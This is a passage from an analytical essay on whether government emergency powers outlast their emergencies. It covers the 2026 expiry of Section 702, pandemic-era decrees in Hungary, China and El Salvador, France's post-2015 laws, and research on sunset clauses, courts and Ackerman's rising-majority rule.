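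The count also rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413 (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, is more worried about a smaller category of sensitive searches, including those for politicians, activists and journalists. He wrote in a letter to colleagues (Wyden, 2026) that these had more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI refused to explain why. The increase does not prove abuse, but the internal approvals added in 2024 rely on the FBI to restrain itself.

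### Is Section 702 more useful?

The oversight board reached a very different verdict on Section 702 in its July 2014 report. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism included information from the programme. In about thirty cases it gave investigators their first sign of an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about twenty more it helped an existing investigation. Zazi's planned attack was one of the plots the programme uncovered.

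The board considered the core of the programme lawful, but warned that incidental collection and searches for Americans brought it close to the constitutional limit. In 2023 the board again found the programme valuable, and a three-to-two majority recommended that a court approve the FBI's searches for Americans. These conclusions are compatible because the cases that best support the programme began with surveillance of a foreigner, which a warrant rule for Americans would not affect.

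An April 2026 report from the board's staff is more favourable to the government. It found that Section 702 still had significant intelligence value and that the 2024 reforms had improved compliance. But by then only one of the board's five seats was filled, as Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) noted. President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in January 2025.

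CIA director John Ratcliffe called Section 702 "indispensable" in endorsements published by the Senate Republican Leader (2026), and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that losing it would increase the danger to American forces. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. That figure measures how heavily analysts use it, but not how much they would lose if they had to rely on other sources. The cases the board checked in 2014 are better evidence of the programme's value, though they are now old.

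### Expired but still operating

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and until 2026 Congress renewed it before the deadline or within about an hour after it.

| Date | What Congress did | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created Section 702 | 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | 31 December 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it for six years after a short extension | 31 December 2023 |
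| December 2023 | Passed a short extension | 19 April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with new limits on the FBI | 20 April 2026 |
| 18 April 2026 | Passed a short extension | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | Passed another short extension | 12 June 2026 |

In late April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 by 235 to 191, but the Senate did not take it up. Some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Most Democrats turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. On 11 June the House rejected one more short extension, and Section 702 expired the next day. Trump then said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

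The surveillance continued because the law lets existing court orders run until they expire, and the court had approved a new set for one year on 17 March 2026. In 2008 Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under an earlier law that had since expired, and the court ruled that the order was still valid. The Brennan Center points out that Congress has since made this rule clearer.

By July, legislators who had warned of disaster in June were no longer in a hurry. Roll Call attributes this partly to the continuing collection. The rule prevents a sudden gap in intelligence but also weakens the deadline meant to force Congress to decide.

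After 17 March 2027, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, which would be almost impossible for hundreds of thousands of people. The Republican chairmen of two Senate committees, Cotton and Grassley, have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would bring the programme closer to how it began in 2001, when it rested on the president's authority alone.

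Supporters of Section 702 would rather renew it before the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and one plan is to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act before then because he expects "a very different 702" otherwise. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want a warrant requirement. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill.

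### What became of each power

The bulk collection of phone records ended after a leak exposed it and reviewers found little benefit, and the NSA later gave up on the program that replaced it. Section 702 has much better evidence in its favour, but Congress let it expire, mainly because many members did not trust the officials who would use it. Several less famous powers from 2001 had no expiry date, so Congress never had to decide whether to renew them.

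| Power | Created | Abused or misapplied | Narrowed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection of phone records | Secret order in 2001; under Section 215 from 2006 | The oversight board and two appeals courts found that Section 215 did not authorise it | 2015 | Ended in 2019; authority lapsed in 2020 |
| Other business records (Section 215) | 2001, widening a 1998 law | Served as the basis for bulk collection | 2015 | Lapsed in 2020, except for older investigations; 1998 rules apply |
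| Foreigners' communications (Section 702) | 2008, replacing a secret programme of 2001 | Improper FBI searches for Americans | 2024 | Expired in June 2026; collection can continue until March 2027 |
| Roving wiretaps for foreign intelligence | 2001 | No comparable finding | 2006 | Lapsed in 2020, except for older investigations |
| Secret searches | 2001 | Used mostly in drug cases | 2006 | Permanent |
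| National security letters | Before 2001; widened that year | Frequent breaches of the rules | 2006 and 2015 | Permanent |

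## What became of the emergency powers taken during COVID-19?

In early 2020, governments around the world took emergency powers within weeks of each other and used them on their own populations to slow a virus. The surveillance powers that followed 9/11, by contrast, belonged to one government, which justified them by pointing to an enemy. Most of the COVID-19 powers have since lapsed, but Hungary's government kept its powers for most of six years, and some laws that other governments passed during that period have no end date.

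### What governments did

Most of the shares below come from International IDEA's *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022), which tracked pandemic responses in 166 countries. The election count is from International IDEA's *Global Overview of COVID-19 Impact on Elections* (2020, updated until February 2022). The figure for legislatures is from *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) and covers 144 countries up to June 2021.

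| Power | How many countries used it |
|---|---|
| State of emergency of some kind | 59 percent |
| Rule by decree or other serious limits on the legislature | 27 percent (39 of 144) |
| Limits on assembly | 98 percent |
| Lockdown | At least 89 percent |
| Border closures | At least 86 percent |
| Contact-tracing app | 51 percent |
| Postponed elections | At least 80 countries and territories, 42 of which delayed national votes |

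Governments rarely cancelled the elections they postponed, and at least 65 countries and territories had held their delayed votes by February 2022. Digital contact tracing varied more between countries. Many European apps stored contacts only on the user's phone, while South Korea published the movements of infected people in enough detail to identify some of them. Ecuador's emergency decree let the government electronically track people under quarantine, according to ICNL's *COVID-19 Civic Freedom Tracker*, a database of emergency laws.

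Whether a government declared an emergency was a poor indicator of how harshly it behaved. International IDEA found that most of the countries where civil liberties declined furthest had never declared an emergency. Authoritarian governments did not need to, and the strongest democracies could pass ordinary laws fast enough. Weak democracies and partly authoritarian states declared emergencies most often.

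In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) examined why governments declared states of emergency. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's, had declared one. The economists compared each country's infections and hospital capacity with the extra powers its constitution grants in an emergency, such as censoring the media or dissolving parliament. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when they stood to gain more power from it. Those that could already issue far-reaching decrees tended to do that instead. Argentina's president issued about 50 decrees without declaring an emergency.

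Their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant" is too strong, because their results show that emergency declarations became more likely as recorded infections rose. Hospital capacity made no difference, however, even though many leaders had said they were acting to protect hospitals. Governments that declared an emergency were no more likely than others to arrest or obstruct journalists.

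### How V-Dem scored the violations

The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that measures democracy, set out to separate abuses from legitimate restrictions. As Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pandemic backsliding*, its researchers started from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states suspend some rights in an emergency if the measures are necessary, temporary and non-discriminatory. They did not count lockdowns, school closures or postponed elections as violations in themselves. They counted seven practices:

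- discriminating against a group
- breaching rights that the treaty never allows states to suspend, such as freedom from torture
- enforcing the rules with abusive force
- setting no time limit
- sidelining the legislature
- spreading official disinformation about the virus
- restricting the media

Researchers scored each practice from 0 to 3, except the missing time limit, which they scored from 0 to 2. They divided the total by the maximum of 20, so a country's index runs from 0 (no violations) to 1.

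Between March 2020 and June 2021, only 13 of the 144 countries had no violations. Another 30 had minor violations, 57 had moderate ones, and 44 had major ones, defined as a score of at least 0.35. Autocracies did worse on average, but 35 democracies had moderate or major violations. Media restrictions were the most common type of violation. That result partly reflects conditions before the pandemic, because the researchers could not always tell new restrictions from old ones and took the general state of press freedom into account.

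The average violation score also fell, from 0.24 in spring 2020 to 0.18 a year later, and the number of countries with major violations dropped from 37 to 19. Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears for democracy had not come true, though many countries still had measures without a time limit.

Some of the restrictions were in ordinary laws, which do not expire when an emergency ends. Nearly a quarter of the countries that International IDEA tracked passed new rules on disinformation, some of them permanent. Azerbaijan made website owners liable for "false information" in March 2020 and approved an even more restrictive media law in February 2022.

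### Did the violations save lives?

Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's score and its reported COVID-19 deaths in 2020, after controlling for health spending, the age of the population and the level of democracy. Two of the seven practices, however, had a fairly consistent link to reported deaths. Abusive enforcement was associated with more reported deaths, perhaps because violence made people less willing to obey, or because governments used violence where people were already disobeying. Media restrictions were associated with fewer reported deaths, which the researchers suspect reflects concealment.

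Excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level, is harder to conceal, and using it gave much the same overall result. But only 63 of the countries had the data, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Although there was no relationship overall, higher scores went with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth, and three quarters of data are too few to settle the question.

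The study is evidence against the claim that governments had to silence journalists, bypass parliament or beat people in the street to control the virus, though it did not test lockdowns. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* supports the same conclusion, finding lower excess mortality in more democratic countries.

### Hungary's six-year emergency

On 30 March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. The law also set prison terms of up to five years for spreading false or distorted claims that could hinder the response, an offence vague enough to frighten reporters. The V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes the offence more broadly, as reporting about COVID-19. Orbán's coalition had a two-thirds majority and could have passed any law it liked, so the decrees mainly spared it debate and delay.

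The government ended this first "state of danger" in June 2020 but declared another in November, which parliament kept extending. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then replaced the pandemic as the justification. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country, and Orbán declared one from 25 May. Daily News Hungary counts more than 170 decrees issued on that basis over the next four years.

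Many of the decrees had nothing to do with the war. On 3 February 2026 Hungary's government used one to end court cases over a levy on local councils, including a case brought by Budapest, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026). By then, constitutional amendments required parliament's permission for any decree that overrode a law, but the committee, a human rights group, considered this requirement worthless while the government controlled two-thirds of the seats.

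Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until the end of May. At least 160 decrees were still in force and would have lapsed when the emergency ended, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). The outgoing government refused. On 9 May the new parliament used its first sitting to turn emergency decrees into ordinary law, and the state of danger ended on 14 May.

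The laws that survived include a fuel subsidy, limits on retailers' profit margins and a pause on some farmers' loan repayments. DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) also lists simpler administrative procedures and rules on energy supply. These measures do not resemble the fire decree of 1933, and voters were able to remove the government that had ruled by decree. But the case shows how a state can come to depend on an emergency, so that even people who oppose the emergency need more time to end it. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that emergency legislation expire automatically unless it survives broad public discussion and the usual parliamentary readings. Hungary's decrees did expire automatically, but parliament voted at its first sitting, which left little time for discussion.

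### Where parliaments and courts set limits

Botswana's emergency was long too, but it stayed within the constitution. The president declared it for 21 days from 2 April 2020 and called a special session of parliament, which debated it on live television and approved a six-month term. Parliament renewed it every six months and let it expire in September 2021. The auditor general later found the measures justified and recommended better laws for future crises.

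In Malawi, judges stopped President Peter Mutharika's national lockdown because he had bypassed the legislature, and told lawmakers to write a new law to prevent a repeat. Lesotho's High Court ruled in April 2020 that the prime minister had shut parliament illegally. Parliament resumed, and the country's V-Dem score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. New Zealand's High Court found that the country's lockdown was a justified limit on rights, but that the stay-at-home order had no legal basis for the first nine days.

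Court rulings limit emergency powers only if the government obeys them. El Salvador's courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary arrests under the COVID-19 rules. Police had detained hundreds of people, some before the government had announced the restrictions they were accused of breaking. Bukele defied the rulings, and in May 2021 he orchestrated the removal of the judges who had issued them.

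Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries for *The Bound Executive* and concluded that courts, legislatures and local governments had restrained national leaders far more than theorists of emergency rule expect. They think those theorists had generalised from wars and attacks, in which the executive holds most of the information and must act at once. In a pandemic, knowledge is scattered among hospitals and towns, events move more slowly, and the national government needs local officials to carry out its orders. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of lawsuits against a government also show how often it tried to exceed its powers. Both readings fit Malawi, where a court stopped a president who had overreached.

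### China's controls and their sudden end

China never declared a constitutional state of emergency. On 23 January 2020 the authorities sealed off Wuhan, the city of 11 million where doctors had identified the first cases, and kept it closed for 76 days. They then tried to eliminate every new outbreak with mass testing, compulsory quarantine and local lockdowns. Phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could enter a shop or board a train.

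For about two years this kept recorded infections very low. But the codes also gave officials a way to confine anyone. In June 2022 officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. The authorities punished five officials after a public outcry.

The Omicron variant spread too easily for China's zero-COVID policy to contain it without intolerable hardship. Shanghai locked down most of its 25 million people for about two months in spring 2022. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, but officials denied this. Protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some protesters called on President Xi Jinping to step down.

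On 7 December the government dropped most testing requirements and let people with mild infections isolate at home. A month later it stopped quarantining travellers from abroad. The protests probably affected the timing, but they were not the only cause. Infections were already at record levels, the economy was suffering, and the government had begun to loosen the rules in early November.

China's government had not prepared for the wave of infections that followed the end of its controls, and many of the oldest people had not had a booster. Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals in the first five weeks. Outside estimates of total deaths range from about one million to nearly two million. No court or legislature had any part in ending the controls, and none could stop the government from bringing them back.

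### Why did the pandemic not lead to war?

The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The most obvious reason no war followed is that there was no deliberate attacker. The dispute over the virus's origin partly tests that explanation, because many Americans came to blame China.

Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people, probably at a market in Wuhan. Others suspect an accident at a Wuhan laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. In 2021 US intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon but disagreed about where it came from. The FBI thought a laboratory accident more likely, with moderate confidence. The Energy Department reached the same view in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. A WHO advisory group said in June 2025 that the available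 evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary data.

The pandemic worsened an existing rivalry between the United States and China, which had been in a trade war since 2018. President Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. Trump accused the WHO of deferring to China and began to withdraw the United States from it in 2020. President Biden reversed the decision, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025. The United States banned most travel from China in January 2020 and kept the ban until autumn 2021, long after US cases had far exceeded China's.

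Even Americans who were sure of a lab leak mostly alleged an accident and a cover-up, which few people regard as grounds for war. China, unlike the Taliban, also has nuclear weapons, so the lack of an attacker cannot alone explain American restraint in 2020.

The pandemic's gradual onset explains less, because most of the 99 emergency declarations came within a few weeks in March 2020, and people quickly became frightened enough to accept confinement in their homes. Still, the pandemic had no single day like 11 September, and deaths that continue daily for years may shock people less over time.

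The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that people can react as strongly to disease as to violence when they believe somebody spread it deliberately. The letters killed only five people, yet they helped persuade Congress to set aside $5.6 billion in 2004 for drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. Several Western leaders gained support in the first weeks of the pandemic, much as they might have after an attack, but they had no enemy to direct it against.

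### Why did governments spend so little on preventing another one?

The US government spent about $4.6 trillion on its response to the pandemic. In 2022 Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, under 2 percent of that sum, to prepare for future biological threats, but Congress did not provide it. In 2021 a panel advising the G20 group of large economies called for at least $15 billion a year in new international funding, $10 billion of it for a new global fund. The World Bank set up a fund in 2022 that raised about $2 billion in its first year or so. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed negotiations on its most contested part, which covers sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

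Congress passed a major reform after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which nobody caused on purpose, so the lack of an enemy cannot fully explain why reform was weak after COVID-19. But the spill had one obvious culprit and a remedy that Congress could impose on an industry. After COVID-19, Americans blamed China, Trump, state governors, public health officials or each other. The US government had helped to fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan laboratory, so even those who blamed China had reason to hold Washington partly responsible. Divided blame therefore seems to explain the weak reform better than it explains the absence of war.

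The emergency measures also turned many people against preparedness. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) recounts that all fifty US governors used emergency powers during the pandemic and that many state legislatures then took some of those powers away. He calls this a shortsighted overcorrection that may breach state constitutions. Legislators who had watched a governor close churches and businesses for months had reason to want a say in the next emergency. In those states, the crisis left governors with less emergency power than before, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts.

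## Do emergency powers end when the emergency does?

Some American governors lost powers after the pandemic, which runs counter to the ratchet effect, the idea that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis. But a few counterexamples can't settle what usually happens. Scholars have argued about the ratchet effect since Higgs published *Crisis and Leviathan*, and much of the disagreement is about when an emergency power counts as having ended.

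### How the ratchet is supposed to work

Higgs divided each crisis into five stages (quoted in Lanke 2014). Government grows at its normal rate before the crisis, expands quickly when it begins, stays large while it lasts, shrinks during what Higgs called retrenchment, and then returns to normal growth.

The ratchet depends on how far government shrinks in the fourth stage. Suppose a government of size 100 would have grown to 110 in ten years without a war. If the war takes it to 180 and it then falls to 130 by the end of those ten years, the war has added 20 units. If it falls to 110, there has been no ratchet, even though the government is larger than before the war.

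Higgs gave several reasons why government does not shrink all the way back after a crisis. During the crisis, people demand action, and officials prefer conscription and price controls to taxes because the costs are harder to see. Econlib's *Government Growth* describes how wartime powers then survive in statutes, agency decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Higgs also thought people get used to a bigger government, which makes the next expansion easier.

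The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), objected that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. This is a good objection to crises as the main explanation for big government, but it doesn't rule out that crises have some lasting effect.

### The reply from Posner and Vermeule

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued against the civil liberties version of the ratchet in *Accommodating Emergencies* and again in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They asked what would stop a later government from giving the powers back. If every crisis permanently reduced Americans' liberties, they would have very few left after two centuries of wars. But Americans can criticise their government much more freely now than in 1798 or 1918, when Congress made some criticism a crime. Abraham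 Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, ended after the Civil War.

Posner and Vermeule also questioned whether a ratchet would be bad, because a crisis may teach voters that the old rules were too lax. In a 2004 response, the law professor Mark Tushnet stressed that emergencies make bad policies possible. They answered in *Emergencies and political change* that emergencies can also free a government from a status quo that no longer works.

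Their second claim is that judges should uphold almost any emergency measure that has a rational basis, because the executive knows more about the threat and delay can be dangerous. Posner and Vermeule argue in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democracy is no more likely to fail in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct its failures during emergencies.

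Emergency powers can do lasting harm even when they end with the emergency. During the Second World War, the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and confined them in camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in 1944, after government lawyers had withheld evidence that undermined the military's case. The camps closed soon after the war, but by then many of the prisoners had lost their homes and businesses.

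The survival of an emergency power does not by itself show that the executive has too much authority. For Vermeule (2008), the test is whether executives receive more new authority than rational legislators would give them. That standard is fair, but people who disagree about a power will also disagree about what a rational legislator would do.

Other evidence is easier to observe. Higgs's case is stronger if a power outlasts the threat or if officials use it for purposes lawmakers never discussed, while Posner and Vermeule's is stronger if governments give powers up voluntarily or keep them only after an open debate that opponents could have won. Posner and Vermeule's advice to judges can seldom be tested, because that would require knowing whether measures that courts blocked would have saved lives.

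### France after the attacks of November 2015

On 13 November 2015, Islamic State gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency within hours, under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. The law let police search homes without a judge's permission and let the interior minister place people under house arrest. Only parliament could extend the emergency beyond twelve days. It did so six times, and the emergency lasted until 1 November 2017.

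Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. Officials soon used the powers on people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Two weeks after the attacks, they put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before a United Nations conference in Paris, and in 2016 they barred people from protests against a labour law. France's highest administrative court upheld the activists' house arrests, but the Constitutional Council struck down the copying of computer data during searches and later the power to ban individuals from an area.

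On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end on 26 July. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by six months. That extension is hard to count as a case of emergency powers outlasting the emergency, because the threat plainly remained.

Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, moved weaker versions of the emergency powers into ordinary law before ending the state of emergency. The law took effect at the end of October 2017 and lets officials use these powers only to prevent terrorism.

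| Power | Under the state of emergency | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| Searching homes | Officials ordered searches without a judge | A judge must approve each search |
| Restricting movement | House arrest for up to 12 hours a day | Suspects must stay within an area no smaller than a municipality and may have to report to police daily |
| Closing places of worship | Officials could close them | Officials can close them for up to six months |
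| Security zones | Officials could restrict entry to an area | Officials can set up checkpoints around events at risk of attack |

These four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament postponed the date to July 2021 and then made them permanent. French officials therefore have less power than during the emergency but more than before the attacks, which is the pattern Higgs described. Posner and Vermeule could reply that terrorists were still killing people in France, including the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in October 2020, and that a newly elected parliament debated the 2017 law openly. The way lawmakers decided to keep the powers supports Posner and Vermeule, even though the amount of power that survived supports Higgs.

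### El Salvador's monthly renewals

El Salvador's constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days and lets the legislature renew it only if the original circumstances continue. On 27 March 2022, after a surge of gang killings left more than 80 people dead, the Legislative Assembly approved a "state of exception" for President Nayib Bukele. Police no longer had to tell people why they were arresting them and could hold them for 15 days instead of three before taking them to a judge. In November 2026 the Assembly approved the 57th extension, which runs until 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

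By late September police had detained at least 93,162 people, about 1.5 percent of the population. La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reports that humanitarian groups had recorded more than 6,400 complaints of abuse and 570 deaths in custody. Most of the dead reportedly showed signs of violence. Bukele said in 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people.

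El Salvador's murder rate has fallen sharply, but most of the drop since 2015 came before the emergency. The official rate was 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015, according to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026). It had already fallen to about 18 by 2021, the last full year before the emergency, and it fell about 90% further, to 1.9, by 2024.

The earlier decline may have been fragile. In 2021 the US Treasury accused Salvadoran officials of secretly bargaining with the gangs to keep killings down, and the March 2022 killings may have followed the collapse of such a deal. The official count also leaves out people killed by the security forces. Even so, the mass arrests probably did much to break the gangs' hold on poor neighbourhoods.

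As murders fall, it becomes harder to argue that the circumstances of March 2022 continue. The September 2026 decree instead cited drug trafficking and attempts to recruit young people into gangs. The Assembly passed it without debate, with 57 of its 60 members in favour.

Salvadorans re-elected Bukele by a landslide in 2024, so Posner and Vermeule could say that voters got what they wanted. But the constitution had barred him from running again, and judges his party had appointed to replace those removed in 2021 let him run. Analysts told La Prensa that the government has used the emergency to silence critics. Bukele's popularity seems genuine, but Salvadorans have had little chance to hear the emergency challenged in parliament or in court.

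### The American emergency of 14 September 2001

Three days after 9/11, President Bush declared a national emergency, separately from the military authorisation that Congress passed the same day. The emergency declaration let him call up the National Guard and gave him more freedom to appoint and discharge officers, according to Securing Europe, a Dutch research project. Kleinfeld (2017) pointed out in *We Are Already in a State of Emergency* that the emergency had continued under President Obama. Presidents Trump and Biden renewed it too, so it outlasted the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

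The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to prevent emergencies from continuing indefinitely. It ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and it originally let Congress end one by a simple majority of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply, and has since needed two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency the president wants to keep.

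The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 2019. That February, Trump declared an emergency on the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full (Weitzman 2021). Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

The 2001 emergency shows how a power can last through inertia. The president needs only one short notice a year to renew it, and a president who let it lapse could be blamed after the next attack. The power has clearly outlasted its original emergency, but this is weak evidence of serious harm, because most Americans have never noticed it.

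### Do states of emergency damage democracy?

In the best-known cross-country study, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They combined lists of declared emergencies with the V-Dem Institute's expert ratings of democracy, which showed 54 cases of substantial decline or collapse. As they explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they compared democracies with and without an emergency, accounting for factors such as economic development and inequality.

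*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) estimated that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 percent. Both cover the same countries and years, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on how the analysis was set up. These figures are also relative risks. If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent, and most emergencies would still do no lasting damage.

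They also report that 86 percent of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency eventually collapsed. The article does not give the share that collapsed after declining without an emergency, which readers would need to judge that figure.

The main difficulty is that causation may run the other way. A leader who already wants to escape limits on his power has more reason to declare an emergency. The emergency then precedes the democratic decline in the data, even if the leader would have weakened democracy without it. Insurgencies and coup attempts can also cause both an emergency and a weaker democracy.

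After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. He had already been restricting critics for years, so the emergency does not explain his motive, but it let him go much further and faster.

Controlling for income and inequality does not remove this problem, because neither measures a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney partly acknowledged the problem in 2019, when they compared emergencies to a fever that may be a symptom of an ill democracy and may also make the illness worse, but the title of the second edition does not describe emergencies as a symptom.

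Natural disasters offer a better test, since no government can cause an earthquake to justify a state of emergency. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied established democracies from 1973 to 2018. It found that emergencies declared over man-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. This suggests that a declaration does little harm by itself, and that political conflict or the leader's aims matter more. The difference may instead arise because governments take narrower powers after a flood than after an uprising. Leaders can still exploit natural disasters, as Rafael Trujillo did when he used martial law after a 1930 hurricane to strengthen his new dictatorship in the Dominican Republic.

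The Israel Democracy Institute studied five once-stable democracies that later became much more autocratic. Formal emergency powers damaged democracy in these countries, but so did ordinary laws that worked like them and leaders' talk of urgent threats. The institute chose countries that had already declined, so its study cannot show how often emergencies contribute to decline.

### When do governments declare emergencies, and when do they break the rules?

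Bjørnskov and Voigt, the economists who studied the pandemic declarations, found in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018) that at least 137 countries had at least one state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where the constitution made declaring one easy, but they did not declare more over political turmoil. A demanding procedure may not deter a government that feels threatened by unrest.

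*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) compared 79 countries that have Western-style constitutions. More terrorist attacks made a state of emergency more likely, and repression usually rose substantially once a government had declared one. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. That could mean emergency powers do not stop terrorists, but governments also declare emergencies when they have good reason to expect more violence.

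In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) collected 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their own constitutions more often than democracies did. But in *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk.

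The pandemic result is less surprising given that a government can only break limits that its constitution contains, and an autocrat's constitution may contain few. Strong courts and a free press also make violations easier to find. A count of unlawful emergencies therefore doesn't measure how badly governments treated people.

Studies conflict on whether written rules restrain governments. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that after terrorist attacks, governments increased repression more where the constitution gave them more discretion. But *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025) concluded that governments' responses are driven by the attacks, not by legislation or constitutional limits. The wording of an emergency clause may matter in some countries, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on it.

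### Do sunset clauses, courts or rising majorities help?

No cross-country study appears to isolate the effect of sunset clauses, so the evidence comes from individual laws. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers permanent at the first deadline, and the French parliament did much the same with its 2017 law. But Congress let Sections 215 and 702 lapse after long disputes about how officials had used them. A deadline guarantees another vote, but legislators may not seriously reconsider the powers. El Salvador's Assembly, which Bukele's party dominates, has renewed the emergency 57 times.

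The evidence for court review is somewhat better. Peltz found that abuse was less likely in democracies with an independent high court, and also where opposition parties could investigate the government. This is some evidence against Posner and Vermeule's advice that courts defer, but it isn't conclusive, because countries with independent courts tend to have other protections too. Formal checks can also fail. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that emergencies needing approval from a second chamber of parliament were more likely to be unlawful, perhaps because some governments skipped that step.

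The most ambitious proposal, from the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, would make each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. Ackerman accepted that a government must act fast after an attack, partly to reassure a frightened public. Under the plan in Ackerman (2004), the executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. Eventually, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against renewal.

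The French votes suggest how Ackerman's rule, which requires rising majorities to extend an emergency, might work. In May 2016 the National Assembly approved the third extension by 46 votes to 20, just short of 70 percent. The rule could have ended the emergency then, although the government might have brought in more of the 577 deputies if it had needed them. Two months later, after the Nice attack, the Assembly approved another extension by 489 to 26, enough to meet any of Ackerman's thresholds. The vote in El Salvador, where the opposition holds only three seats, would also have met them. The rule can therefore restrain a government with a modest majority, but not one that has already won an overwhelming majority.

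Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that Ackerman's remedy depends on the politicians he distrusts. If they are too frightened or too ambitious to give up emergency powers, they are unlikely to adopt a rule that forces them to. This is less of a problem for countries writing a new constitution. South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder version of the rule, under which a simple majority can extend an emergency once and later extensions need 60 percent.

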